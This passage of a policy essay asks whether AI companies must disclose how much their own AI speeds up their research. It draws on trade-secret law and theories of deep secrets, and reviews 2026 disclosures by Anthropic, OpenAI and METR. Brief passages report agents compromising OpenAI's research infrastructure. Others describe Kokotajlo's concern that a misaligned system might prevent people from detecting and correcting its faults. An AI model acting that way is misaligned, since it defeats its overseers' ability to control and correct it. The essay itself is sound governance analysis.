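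Companies also have an economic argument for secrecy. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, imagine a music-streaming service that might spend millions on an algorithm to match songs to listeners' moods. Patents and copyright probably won't protect the algorithm, so if an employee could take it to a rival, the service might never build it. Trade secret law, which protects valuable information that a company makes reasonable efforts to hide, gives the service a reason to build it. An AI company that has found a way to speed up its research is in much the same position. Even announcing that something had worked could help its rivals, because they would know the method was worth looking for.

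Companies normally keep new products secret before announcing them. Carmakers, for example, hide new models so that rivals can't copy them and customers don't stop buying the current ones. If every company had to defend its reasons for secrecy in public, the debates would be constant and few people would benefit.

### What carries over

The distinction between deep and shallow secrets applies to companies without adjustment. Scheppele drew it for private disputes, and Pozen notes that most scholars who later used it applied it to contracts, commercial law and insider trading. The new car is a shallow secret because everyone expects a carmaker to be working on one. The speed-up is a deep secret if outsiders know only that the company uses AI in its research and have no reason to suspect a gain as large as tenfold.

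But a secret can be deep without wronging anyone. Suppose the new car comes from a phone manufacturer that nobody imagined was making cars. The manufacturer didn't owe its rivals a warning. But if an established carmaker discovers that the brakes on cars it has already sold fail in heavy rain, the owners have an obvious claim to know, and being a private company doesn't excuse the carmaker's silence. Scheppele's argument is strongest when the target of a secret has a plausible claim to the information, so the case against the AI company depends on whether outsiders have such a claim.

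A company's ownership of information doesn't settle whether a rule made for governments binds it. *The Public History of Trade Secrets* (Kapczynski 2022) argues that trade secret law began as a law of fair competition and business morality, and that lawyers later reinterpreted it as a kind of intellectual property. Kapczynski found several largely forgotten Supreme Court decisions that rejected companies' claims to secrecy when they conflicted with the public's right to know, even though courts at the time were hostile to much regulation. She concludes from these cases that governments may require companies to disclose information as a condition of selling in a market whenever that information helps to explain a product or service. For example, airbag manufacturers once argued that regulators had to keep their airbags' performance confidential, and lost.

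Kapczynski is trying to revive this principle because companies now often win such disputes. When American states tried to make medicine prices public, drug companies argued that the laws would take their trade secrets. She reports that the companies blocked or weakened every one of these laws.

Her principle also applies better to the car than to the speed-up. Once the car is on sale, a regulator can ask how well its brakes work. But the AI company isn't selling its internal system, and customers would learn little about the chatbot they use from the pace of the company's research. A right to know about the speed-up therefore needs some other basis.

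### Dreyfuss's deep secrets

The legal scholar Rochelle Dreyfuss (2024), in *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets*, uses Scheppele's phrase differently. Trade secrets, unlike other intellectual property, have no fixed expiry date. They end when a rival invents the same thing or reverse-engineers a product, or when someone with a legal defence reveals the information. Dreyfuss calls a secret deep when it doesn't come out in any of these ways even though society needs the information. Her examples are the know-how for making crucial medical supplies, the algorithms and training data behind automated decisions that may violate people's rights, and the information needed to repair products and reuse their parts.

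A vaccine manufacturer's process is a shallow secret by Scheppele's definition because everyone knows it exists, but it may be a deep secret by Dreyfuss's. A surprise party is a deep secret by Scheppele's definition but not by Dreyfuss's, since society has no need to hear about it.

The tenfold speed-up could be a deep secret in both senses. Rivals can buy the new car on launch day and take it apart, but nobody can find out how fast a chatbot's makers were working by taking it apart. A rival that independently achieved the same speed-up still wouldn't know that the first company had.

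Dreyfuss looks for ways to require disclosure before the information comes out by itself, while still serving the legitimate goals of trade secrecy law. Like a freedom of information request, an order to disclose works best when people already know what information they are missing. Dreyfuss also makes disclosure conditional on society needing the information. This condition plays the same role as the target's claim in Scheppele's theory, so someone still has to show that society needs to know about the speed-up.

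### Risk to people outside the company

Scheppele's theory requires disclosure of any secret that could ruin the person it is kept from, and there is no obvious reason to exempt secrets that companies keep from strangers.

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to a small group that ran critical infrastructure, and committed $100 million to helping them fix their systems. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, welcomed the decision but objected that the company had made it alone. No regulator could have required Anthropic to restrict access, and no government could have stopped it from releasing the model widely. Reports then emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to the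 model. The hospitals and power grids at risk may never have bought anything from Anthropic.

A carmaker and an AI company may both hide an unfinished or unannounced product, but the AI company's product could endanger third parties before launch. An internal AI system could do serious damage if someone stole it or the company lost control of it. A new car endangers strangers only once it is on the road, when regulators and reviewers can examine it.

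Outsiders have a less clear claim to know how fast the company is working, because a speed-up isn't dangerous in the way that faulty brakes are. The company could promise to warn people as soon as it had a dangerous model and keep its pace private until then. But suppose software companies expect a model like Mythos in two years and plan their repairs accordingly. If all the work leading up to the model went ten times as fast, they would have about ten weeks, and a warning on the day the model was finished would come too late for most of them. The argument for disclosure is weaker if the speed-up does little for dangerous abilities, or if the software companies can use equally good AI to make their repairs.

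Even if some secrets are dangerous enough that they should be disclosed, it can be hard to tell which. If the streaming service's algorithm discriminates against independent musicians, the public benefits from seeing it. If it doesn't, publishing it hurts the company and discourages others from investing. Buccafusco and colleagues describe the resulting paradox, which is that outsiders can't tell which is true without examining the algorithm, but once everyone has examined it, it is no longer secret. Showing it only to a judge or regulator avoids this, but they often lack the resources to examine it properly.

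In the disputes that Buccafusco and colleagues discuss, somebody had asked for the information. A watchdog group, for example, wanted the documents that Boeing had submitted to get its grounded 737 MAX airliners back into service. Nobody asks about a deep secret, so the company would have to report it unprompted. American prosecutors have had a similar duty since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). They must give defendants evidence that might clear them, even if the defendants have no way of knowing that it exists. Pozen points out that this rule follows Scheppele's reasoning, except that one of the two parties is the state.

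The risk from a speed-up gives the company a reason to tell someone who can reduce the danger, but not necessarily to tell everyone. If a competent regulator knew about the speed-up and could act on it, the people at risk might have most of the protection they were owed. If no regulator has that power, as Just Security complained, the case for telling the public is stronger.

### Power over people who cannot leave

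People sometimes can't avoid dealing with a company. Some American courts use COMPAS, a privately owned program that estimates how likely convicted people are to reoffend, in sentencing. A defendant can't ask for a competitor's program, and trade secret protection prevents him from inspecting this one. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, but required written warnings about its limitations and said it must not determine the sentence.

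In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) assesses COMPAS and five other arrangements for governing AI, partly by the philosopher Philip Pettit's principle of non-domination. This principle holds that nobody should have unchecked power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, and that those affected need a practical way to challenge and override decisions about them. Rost rates COMPAS as "strained" by this standard. But he did all the ratings himself and offers the patterns he found only as hypotheses.

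The carmaker's customers can buy another car or keep the one they have, but even people who have never used the AI company's products can't opt out of an economy it has come to dominate. The AI company can't answer that it would never misuse its power, because the principle concerns what the company could do, whatever it intends.

However, the company must really have that power. A tenfold speed-up would give it an enormous advantage if it lasted and no rival could match it, the scenario that worried Stix and colleagues. If its rivals had sped up just as much, or the gains ran out after a few months, it would be a successful business with no special power over anyone. A carmaker that secretly planned to close the only factory in a town might then have more power over the residents than the AI company had over anyone, though they would still have no grounds to complain about its new car model.

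This argument is the closest to the case against government secrecy, because it concerns people subject to power they didn't agree to. If it succeeds, the company must do more than warn them. It owes them what officials owe citizens, including reasons for its decisions and some way to contest them.

### Public money

Taxpayers might claim a right to know what they paid for. The book chapter *New and Heightened Public Private Quid Pro Quos* argues that governments can use public funding to make companies disclose more, including trade secrets needed to use publicly funded inventions. In a talk summarized by Elon University, the legal scholar David Levine listed public-private partnerships, public infrastructure, and public health and safety among the areas where trade secrecy arguably doesn't belong.

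In practice, governments often give up this claim. The public invested heavily in COVID-19 vaccines, but as *Addressing the Risks That Trade Secret Protections Pose for Health and Rights* describes, the American contract with Johnson & Johnson let the company keep its manufacturing know-how and clinical data secret. People learned this only when public pressure got the contracts released in November 2020. Kapczynski describes how Bank of America claimed that its executives' bonuses were trade secrets, even though many came from money meant to rescue banks. The bank lost, but only because the court found it hadn't kept the bonuses secret enough.

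Public money doesn't distinguish an AI company from a carmaker, since a government might subsidise the carmaker's battery factory or buy chatbot subscriptions for its staff. Taxpayers' claim to be told also covers only what their money paid for. They would have a good claim to hear about the speed-up if a government had funded the research behind it, but a government that had only bought subscriptions would have little more claim than any other customer.

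### Promises

A company can also take on an obligation to outsiders by making a promise. Rost calls the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies the governance mechanism actually in effect for the most capable systems, so the governance of those systems depends largely on whether the companies keep their commitments.

If the AI company had published a promise to announce any large speed-up in its research, its silence would mislead outsiders who relied on the promise, because they would conclude that no large speed-up had happened. The company would be doing something close to what Marshall ruled out in *Laidlaw v. Organ*. The promise would also make the secret deeper, as a lie would.

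A company's own promise is the least controversial of the four bases for a claim, because it requires no theory about what companies owe the public. But the company decides whether to make the promise and how to word it. It could later argue that a tenfold speed-up in some parts of its research wasn't "large" overall. Because a company that makes no promise owes nothing on this basis, companies also have a reason to promise less.

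A carmaker could be in the same position if it told buyers that no new model was coming this year and then released one in June. Those buyers could fairly complain. A promise therefore distinguishes the two companies only if just one of them has made it.

### When the demand applies to a company

To apply Thompson's demand to the AI company, someone has to accept that the public at large has a claim to know about the speed-up. They don't have to believe that the company resembles a government or that it doesn't own its methods. The most likely basis for the claim is risk, which doesn't depend on a promise, a subsidy or the company already having great power. The claim has to belong to the public because the company could settle a claim by one customer or funding agency in private.

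The hardest part to accept is that the company shouldn't decide alone when its reasons for silence outweigh the public's claim to know. The objection from private status is strongest here, because we let companies make most decisions of this kind. We can let a carmaker decide when to reveal a new model because everyone will see the car soon and little depends on the timing. But an AI company benefits from silence, and if the speed-up is a deep secret, nobody outside can question its judgement while there is still time to prepare.

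Readers who accept the claim but would still leave the decision to the company can ask for warnings about particular dangers. If they wouldn't leave it to the company, they need a public rule about what AI companies may hide, whom the companies must tell and how soon. The rule could let companies keep their research methods secret. But publishing its own policy wouldn't be enough for a company to satisfy Thompson, because outsiders could criticise the policy but would have no power to change it.

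## What outsiders know about acceleration today

The company that hid a tenfold speed-up is hypothetical. In 2026 the real companies published a good deal about how they use AI in their research, and one of them let outsiders examine its internal data. By November, anyone who followed the news could know that Anthropic and OpenAI were using their own systems to speed up their research, but it was much harder to find out by how much.

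### What the companies publish

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude, its family of AI models, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget, 2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic graded the work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where the AI works entirely on its own. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. Anthropic put none of its work at AL5, but more than 90% at the level of collaboration with AI or higher.

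To get these figures, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how each kind of task was being done, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Outsiders can't check the grades because the records are private. The grades might also be biased in favor of Claude models, but the bias would have to be very large to make a tiny change look like a rise from 1% to 26%.

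The 26% also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take up 26% of everyone's time and now took none, and nothing else had changed, the same research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35x. Claude's help with most of the other work would raise the true figure, and the time people spend supervising the tasks it leads would lower it.

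OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. In the previous six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

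OpenAI also described how much its researchers use agents. Until June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the tenth who used the most were using more than $7,000.

OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days for each human day don't mean that it now does about four times as much research, because an agent that runs for eight hours may get much less done than a person would, or much more. OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which by itself would let researchers run more experiments. OpenAI said that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress" and that the overall pace probably wouldn't rise as fast as these measures, but it gave no estimate of that pace.

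### Estimates of the speed-up

Anthropic has given more definite figures. In an August risk report, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September it published a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 5.5. The company did not find a sustained twofold speed-up due to AI, and Mowshowitz gives its estimate at the time as at least 1.5x. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the estimate was 1.7x, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

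METR's estimate of about a 2x speed-up at Anthropic came on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

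When METR included models from every developer, it got only 1.4. It suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving faster than elsewhere, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x.

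METR's 2x measures the whole increase in Anthropic's pace, and METR guessed that about 80% of that increase was due to AI. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, so Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without AI. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7x. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because Anthropic's staff were already using AI before October 2025. So Anthropic could be moving twice as fast as before even if AI has not yet doubled its pace.

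### Unreleased models that the public has heard of

Companies sometimes announce models they have not released. In July 2025, OpenAI said that an experimental model had earned a gold-medal score on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and that it would not release a model with that ability for several months. In October 2026, it published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by another unreleased model.

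Both models were shallow secrets. Outsiders knew they existed and roughly what they could do in mathematics, and could reasonably infer that OpenAI's best systems were ahead of the ones on sale. They didn't know how the models worked or what else OpenAI was using them for. A company has an obvious reason to announce a mathematical result, which impresses people, but it gains much less from announcing that a model has made the company's engineers faster.

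Anthropic was less willing to have its three recent internal models made public. METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, codenames supplied by Anthropic, which uses other names internally. METR also listed an unreleased model from 2022, as The Indian Express reported. Everyone expects an AI company to be training its next model, so the existence of such a model is never a deep secret. But the models' test scores were important because they provided much of the evidence that Anthropic had sped up.

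Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included. Adding them also raised the estimate from the 1.7x in the Haiku card to METR's 1.9x.

### Figures withheld and figures nobody has

In August, Anthropic published a redacted version of its risk report, and it later showed METR the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that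 one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, since it matched the company's best guess. But "not yet by a factor of 2" covers 1.2x as well as 1.97x, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Readers who took the public wording at face value would have been less likely to ask whether the models had crossed it.

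This is the clearest known case of an AI company withholding a figure about its own acceleration. It was a shallow secret, since readers could see that the public version had been redacted, but they had no particular reason to suspect that the redactions included doubts about this sentence. The public learned of those doubts nearly twelve weeks later, and only because Anthropic had invited METR in.

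Anthropic has withheld much more than this. METR saw records of how efficiently the company trains its models, forecasts for a future model, staff surveys broken down by team, and data on computing power and headcount. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show even METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

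METR was allowed to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The table is a little like Sweden's register of government documents, in that it shows readers what sort of evidence they can't see. It isn't a complete substitute for the evidence, since METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI, so the removed pages can't contain the true speed-up. The obvious way to measure it would be to have some people work without AI and compare them with the rest, as METR once did with software developers. Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research* that when METR tried again, it found that many developers now depend on AI so much that they won't take part if they might have to work without it. METR said that it could no longer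 measure the gain reliably this way.

Asking staff how much AI speeds them up doesn't work much better. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR had found similar faults in a staff survey that Anthropic relied on in an earlier risk report, including its small sample and how the company framed the questions.

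METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

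Under Scheppele's definition, Anthropic is keeping its evidence secret, and in August it kept part of its own estimate secret. It can't be keeping the exact speed-up secret, because it doesn't know it. OpenAI may not know its exact speed-up either. If it has estimated its overall pace and chosen not to say, the estimate is a secret. If it never made an estimate, it is hiding at most the data that someone else could use to make one. Outsiders can't tell which is true, though OpenAI said it was still learning how to measure these things.

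### Indicators and what they can settle

A secret is shallow by Pozen's definition only if outsiders have some ability to estimate its content. Whether they can depends on what they are able to observe. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of CSET's July 2025 workshop, set out three kinds of evidence about how far AI has automated AI research:

- **General abilities that full automation would probably need.** These include finishing tasks that take people months, coping with "messy" tasks whose goals are vague, and learning new things on the job.
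- **Benchmarks of research work.** They range from writing software, through running experiments, to having ideas and setting a research strategy. In January 2026 the workshop's authors knew of no benchmarks for the last two.
- **Signs inside the companies.** Examples are how the companies divide their research spending, whom they hire, how big a task they trust to AI, how far their internal models are ahead of the released ones, how fast their training methods improve, and what their researchers think.

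Outsiders can collect the first two kinds, but these measure a model's abilities rather than its effect on a company's pace. Anthropic itself says that public benchmarks can't show this effect and that seeing it takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

Toner and colleagues found that outsiders relied almost entirely on "patchy" voluntary releases for that evidence. Companies have little reason to spend money on collecting the information. Publishing what they do collect may help their rivals, and they may prefer to share whatever supports the story they want to tell investors. The last reason may apply to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings. A company in that position might want investors to hear that its research has doubled in speed, but it would be less keen for regulators to hear it.

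The companies have released more information since January. OpenAI and Anthropic have published data on the tasks they hand to AI, and METR has published a measure of Anthropic's progress and some of its researchers' views. But each company chose its own measures, so nobody can tell whether 3.1 agent-workdays at OpenAI means more or less automation than 26% of the work at Anthropic. Later figures may be easier to compare, because OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and Anthropic used Epoch's levels.

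Toner and colleagues warned that even good data might not settle whether progress will accelerate or plateau, and Anthropic's 26% figure is an example. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates the figures to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly full automation by the end of that year. Someone who expects a plateau could reply that Claude has taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so a rapid rise only means reaching the hard ones sooner. OpenAI's finding that its agents still do very little high-level planning fits this view, though someone who expects acceleration would answer that planning is simply the last task to be automated.

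This argument is mostly about the future, while a secret about acceleration is about the present. People who disagree completely about 2028 can still agree that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose nearly twice as fast over the past year. They might disagree about how much real research ability the scores represent, but that disagreement is much smaller.

Before November, many outsiders would have misjudged the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, although its job is to measure such things. Mowshowitz says he wasn't surprised, and Anthropic's 1.5x figure in September gave careful readers a reasonable starting point. But that figure, like METR's, came from inside the company. Outsiders who relied only on what they could observe had the released models, which were compatible with hardly any acceleration.

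Since November, outsiders have been able to make a rough estimate of Anthropic's pace, between 1.3x and 3x. A year at 1.3x equals about sixteen months of progress at the old pace, and a year at 3x equals three years. That difference matters a great deal to a government planning its response, but the range does exclude both no change and a tenfold speed-up. For OpenAI, outsiders have only the word "meaningfully" and the figures on agent use. They could assume that OpenAI resembles Anthropic, but that would be a guess based on a single estimate for a different company.

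### How late the news arrives

The public learns fairly quickly that AI is doing more of the research. OpenAI published its mid-August figures about three weeks later, and Anthropic published its August figure in mid-September. News about particular models and events takes longer. Model 2 finished training in July, and METR's readers learned of it in November. Anthropic's unreleased model from 2022 appeared on METR's list about four years later.

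OpenAI's July 2026 account of an internal deployment is a stronger example, because the company had paused and resumed the deployment before the public heard about the pause or the resumption. Outsiders could judge the decision afterwards but had no chance to object beforehand. Pozen would count that against OpenAI however careful its staff had been.

The same summer also shows that a true announcement can leave out what outsiders most need to know. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. People who heard about these measures might well have assumed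 that OpenAI's research was slowing down.

On 6 September, OpenAI published data showing that this was only partly true. Computing power for reinforcement learning did fall sharply after 20 July. But in the week after the August restrictions, the share going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI deserves credit for volunteering this, since nobody outside could have worked it out, but it did so a month after the event.

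### Grading the present case

The table grades the secret at two levels of detail. The broad secret is that a company uses its own AI to speed up its research. The narrow secret is how much faster the research goes, and the two companies have separate rows for it because one has disclosed much more than the other.

| What is described | How many know it exists | What sorts of people | How much outsiders know | When they find out | Depth |
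|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That Anthropic and OpenAI speed up their research with their own AI | Anyone who follows the news | The public, the press, rivals and governments | The companies' own accounts, with figures on use | Within weeks | Hardly a secret |
| How much faster Anthropic's research goes | Anyone who read about METR's findings | Staff and METR have seen the evidence; everyone else has the estimate | About 2x the old pace, possibly 1.3x to 3x | Up to several months late | Shallow |
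| How much faster OpenAI's research goes | Anyone who read OpenAI's post | Staff only, as far as outsiders know | "Meaningfully" faster, with no overall figure | Not yet | Between shallow and deep |

At the broad level, the companies are barely keeping a secret, and it is not a deep one. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), in the business magazine Fortune, reported OpenAI's claims and a warning from its chief scientist that faster progress was creating new dangers. Infobae covered METR's findings in Spanish. Toner and colleagues wrote in January that in many circles the automation of AI research was "almost unheard of", and plenty of people still haven't heard of it. But Scheppele's test is whether they had reason to know, and people who don't read the news still had reason to know, like the employee who never checked the calendar.

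At the narrow level, Anthropic's secret is shallow under both definitions, because outsiders know that the company is withholding evidence and can estimate what that evidence shows. It is close to being deep, though, because the estimate depends on one organisation, METR, which Anthropic chose to admit and whose evidence it could remove. METR can say what it concluded and that Anthropic redacted its report, but it can't make the company release anything. Like the Justice Department lawyers in Pozen's example, METR has different duties from the people who keep the secret, but the lawyers' position didn't depend on an invitation. Infobae reports that METR admits the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

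OpenAI's speed-up is harder to classify. Scheppele would call it a shallow secret if OpenAI has an estimate, since outsiders know enough to ask for one. Pozen also requires that outsiders be able to guess the answer, and OpenAI's figures show at most that it is greater than 1. The speed-up therefore falls between his definitions of deep and shallow secrets, as does the government programme that officials acknowledge but refuse to describe. OpenAI says companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Publishing a single figure for its overall pace, even one as rough as METR's, would move its own case to the row above.

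## Whether a large speed-up could be hidden altogether

METR could estimate Anthropic's pace only because the company gave it access. Suppose instead that a company's research jumps to four times its old pace. The company keeps selling its products, and only its leaders and a few dozen researchers know about the speed-up.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, discussed a more extreme version of this case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He thought there was a good chance that, before the end of the decade, someone would train artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He expected that by default only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know about it for some months.

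He guessed that about three to nine months typically passed between a company first having a new capability and announcing it. He gave no data, but GPT-4's six months fits the range, as do the roughly four months before the public heard of Anthropic's Model 2. He predicted that leaders would try to keep AGI secret for longer, even while using it to build more powerful systems, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing to catch up, and being shut down by the government.

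Kokotajlo thinks this would be dangerous because only a few dozen people would judge whether the system was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its makers intended. A similarly small group of company leaders and executive-branch officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Some faults would be easy to correct, but others would lead the system to stop people from noticing and correcting them. If the system was more capable than its makers, one fault like that could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned system that the small group believes is aligned.

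If the system turned out to be aligned, the same group would have unprecedented power. Even well-meaning people might be reluctant to give it up, for example because they feared being tried for reckless decisions they had made.

Kokotajlo's prediction of catastrophe depends on several uncertain claims about how AI systems develop, and he says he isn't confident in it. But he also makes a more modest argument, which resembles Pozen's about government. He estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking whether the systems were safe. A small group would probably miss some mistakes that all those people would catch, whether or not the mistakes were catastrophic.

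He expects even company leaders with bad intentions to tell the White House. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. Citizens would gain little from the president knowing, because the president would be helping to keep the secret instead of objecting on their behalf.

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would start a race, which someone who cut corners on safety would win. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He proposes that companies tell the public what their latest systems can do, without releasing the systems' files. Companies would publish their best internal test scores once those scores passed some threshold, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to their internal models. They would also publish their reasons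 for thinking the systems safe and let staff criticise those reasons in public.

In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one commenter objected that openness would help other American companies, which probably don't spy on each other as well as governments do. Those companies could use the information to choose which research to pursue and to raise money. Another commenter replied that the important question was whether a closer race would make companies spend less on safety, and whether that would outweigh the benefit of involving more people. The objection is stronger against giving outsiders access to models than against publishing a rough figure for the pace of research, though rivals would learn from even a rough figure that there was something to look for.

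Kokotajlo also wants chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret, even if they doubt that anyone could. The promise would barely restrict them if they were right, and if secret training turned out to be possible, it would give outsiders grounds to insist on being told.

### What a constant lag would hide

Suppose a company works at $a$ times its old pace and always announces its progress $L$ months late. Measured in months of work at the old pace, the progress it hides is

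$$H = a \times L$$

With a constant lag of six months, the middle of Kokotajlo's range, a company moving at four times the normal pace hides 24 months of progress instead of six. Across his full range of three to nine months, it hides one to three years of progress.

That much hidden progress takes time to build up. For the first six months after the jump, the public sees only what the company had developed before the jump, so its products seem to improve at the usual rate while the hidden progress grows by three months' worth every month. After that, the products start to improve four times as fast, and anyone who tests them can notice. A constant lag therefore hides a jump for only about the length of the lag.

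The jump would stay hidden for longer if the company's products kept improving at the old rate. This might happen if the company kept its best models to itself, or couldn't make them safe enough to sell. The table compares the two cases, again for an illustrative company that speeds up to four times its normal pace.

| Months since the jump | Months of progress hidden, constant six-month lag | Months of progress hidden, products improve at the old rate | Lag in the second case, in months |
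|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 36 | 9 |
| 12 | 24 | 42 | 10.5 |

In the second case, the company is three years ahead of its own products after ten months, but its newest product is only nine months behind the laboratory. That lag is still within Kokotajlo's range, so it would not seem strange even to an outsider who knew about it.

This makes it less useful for the public to know that companies have unreleased models. People who follow AI expect such models, but they have to guess from experience how much better those models are, and they are used to much smaller gaps. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

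By late November 2026, the public had reason to expect a bigger gap between unreleased and public models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

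But "far more powerful" could mean that research had sped up, or that the companies were waiting longer to release their models. If they never release some models, those models have no lag to measure, and outsiders can't infer the pace of research from product release dates.

### Staff and leaks

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether a company could hide a very large speed-up. The author imagines AI systems speeding up AI research until they surpass people in every interesting domain, perhaps within months. The author describes the post as "takes" that may not be rigorous, and concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

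One obstacle to hiding a large speed-up is that the company's researchers would normally notice it, and someone might talk. Mills's sources did talk, although they were more worried about the models' dangers than about secrecy. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* discusses the leaked text of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been quietly promoting. Wiblin thinks staff can also restrain companies without leaking, because companies worry that people who come to see them as the bad guys will leave or refuse to join.

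This obstacle gets weaker as AI does more of the work, since fewer people need to know. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a scenario in which a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. Kokotajlo also expects AGI research to need fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that became public in 2018. A company that needed fewer researchers would have less reason to fear losing them, so the restraint Wiblin describes would weaken too.

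The AI systems would have information about the speed-up. Kokotajlo expects a small group to decide in private, among other things, whether AI systems should ever report their makers.

There is some evidence that companies are moving in this direction. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports an Anthropic study that found the share of beginners among its new technical staff fell from 27% to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026. By August, the agents that staff directed ran for six times as long as the staff worked. But Anthropic's technical teams kept growing, and the study can't show that AI caused the change in hiring.

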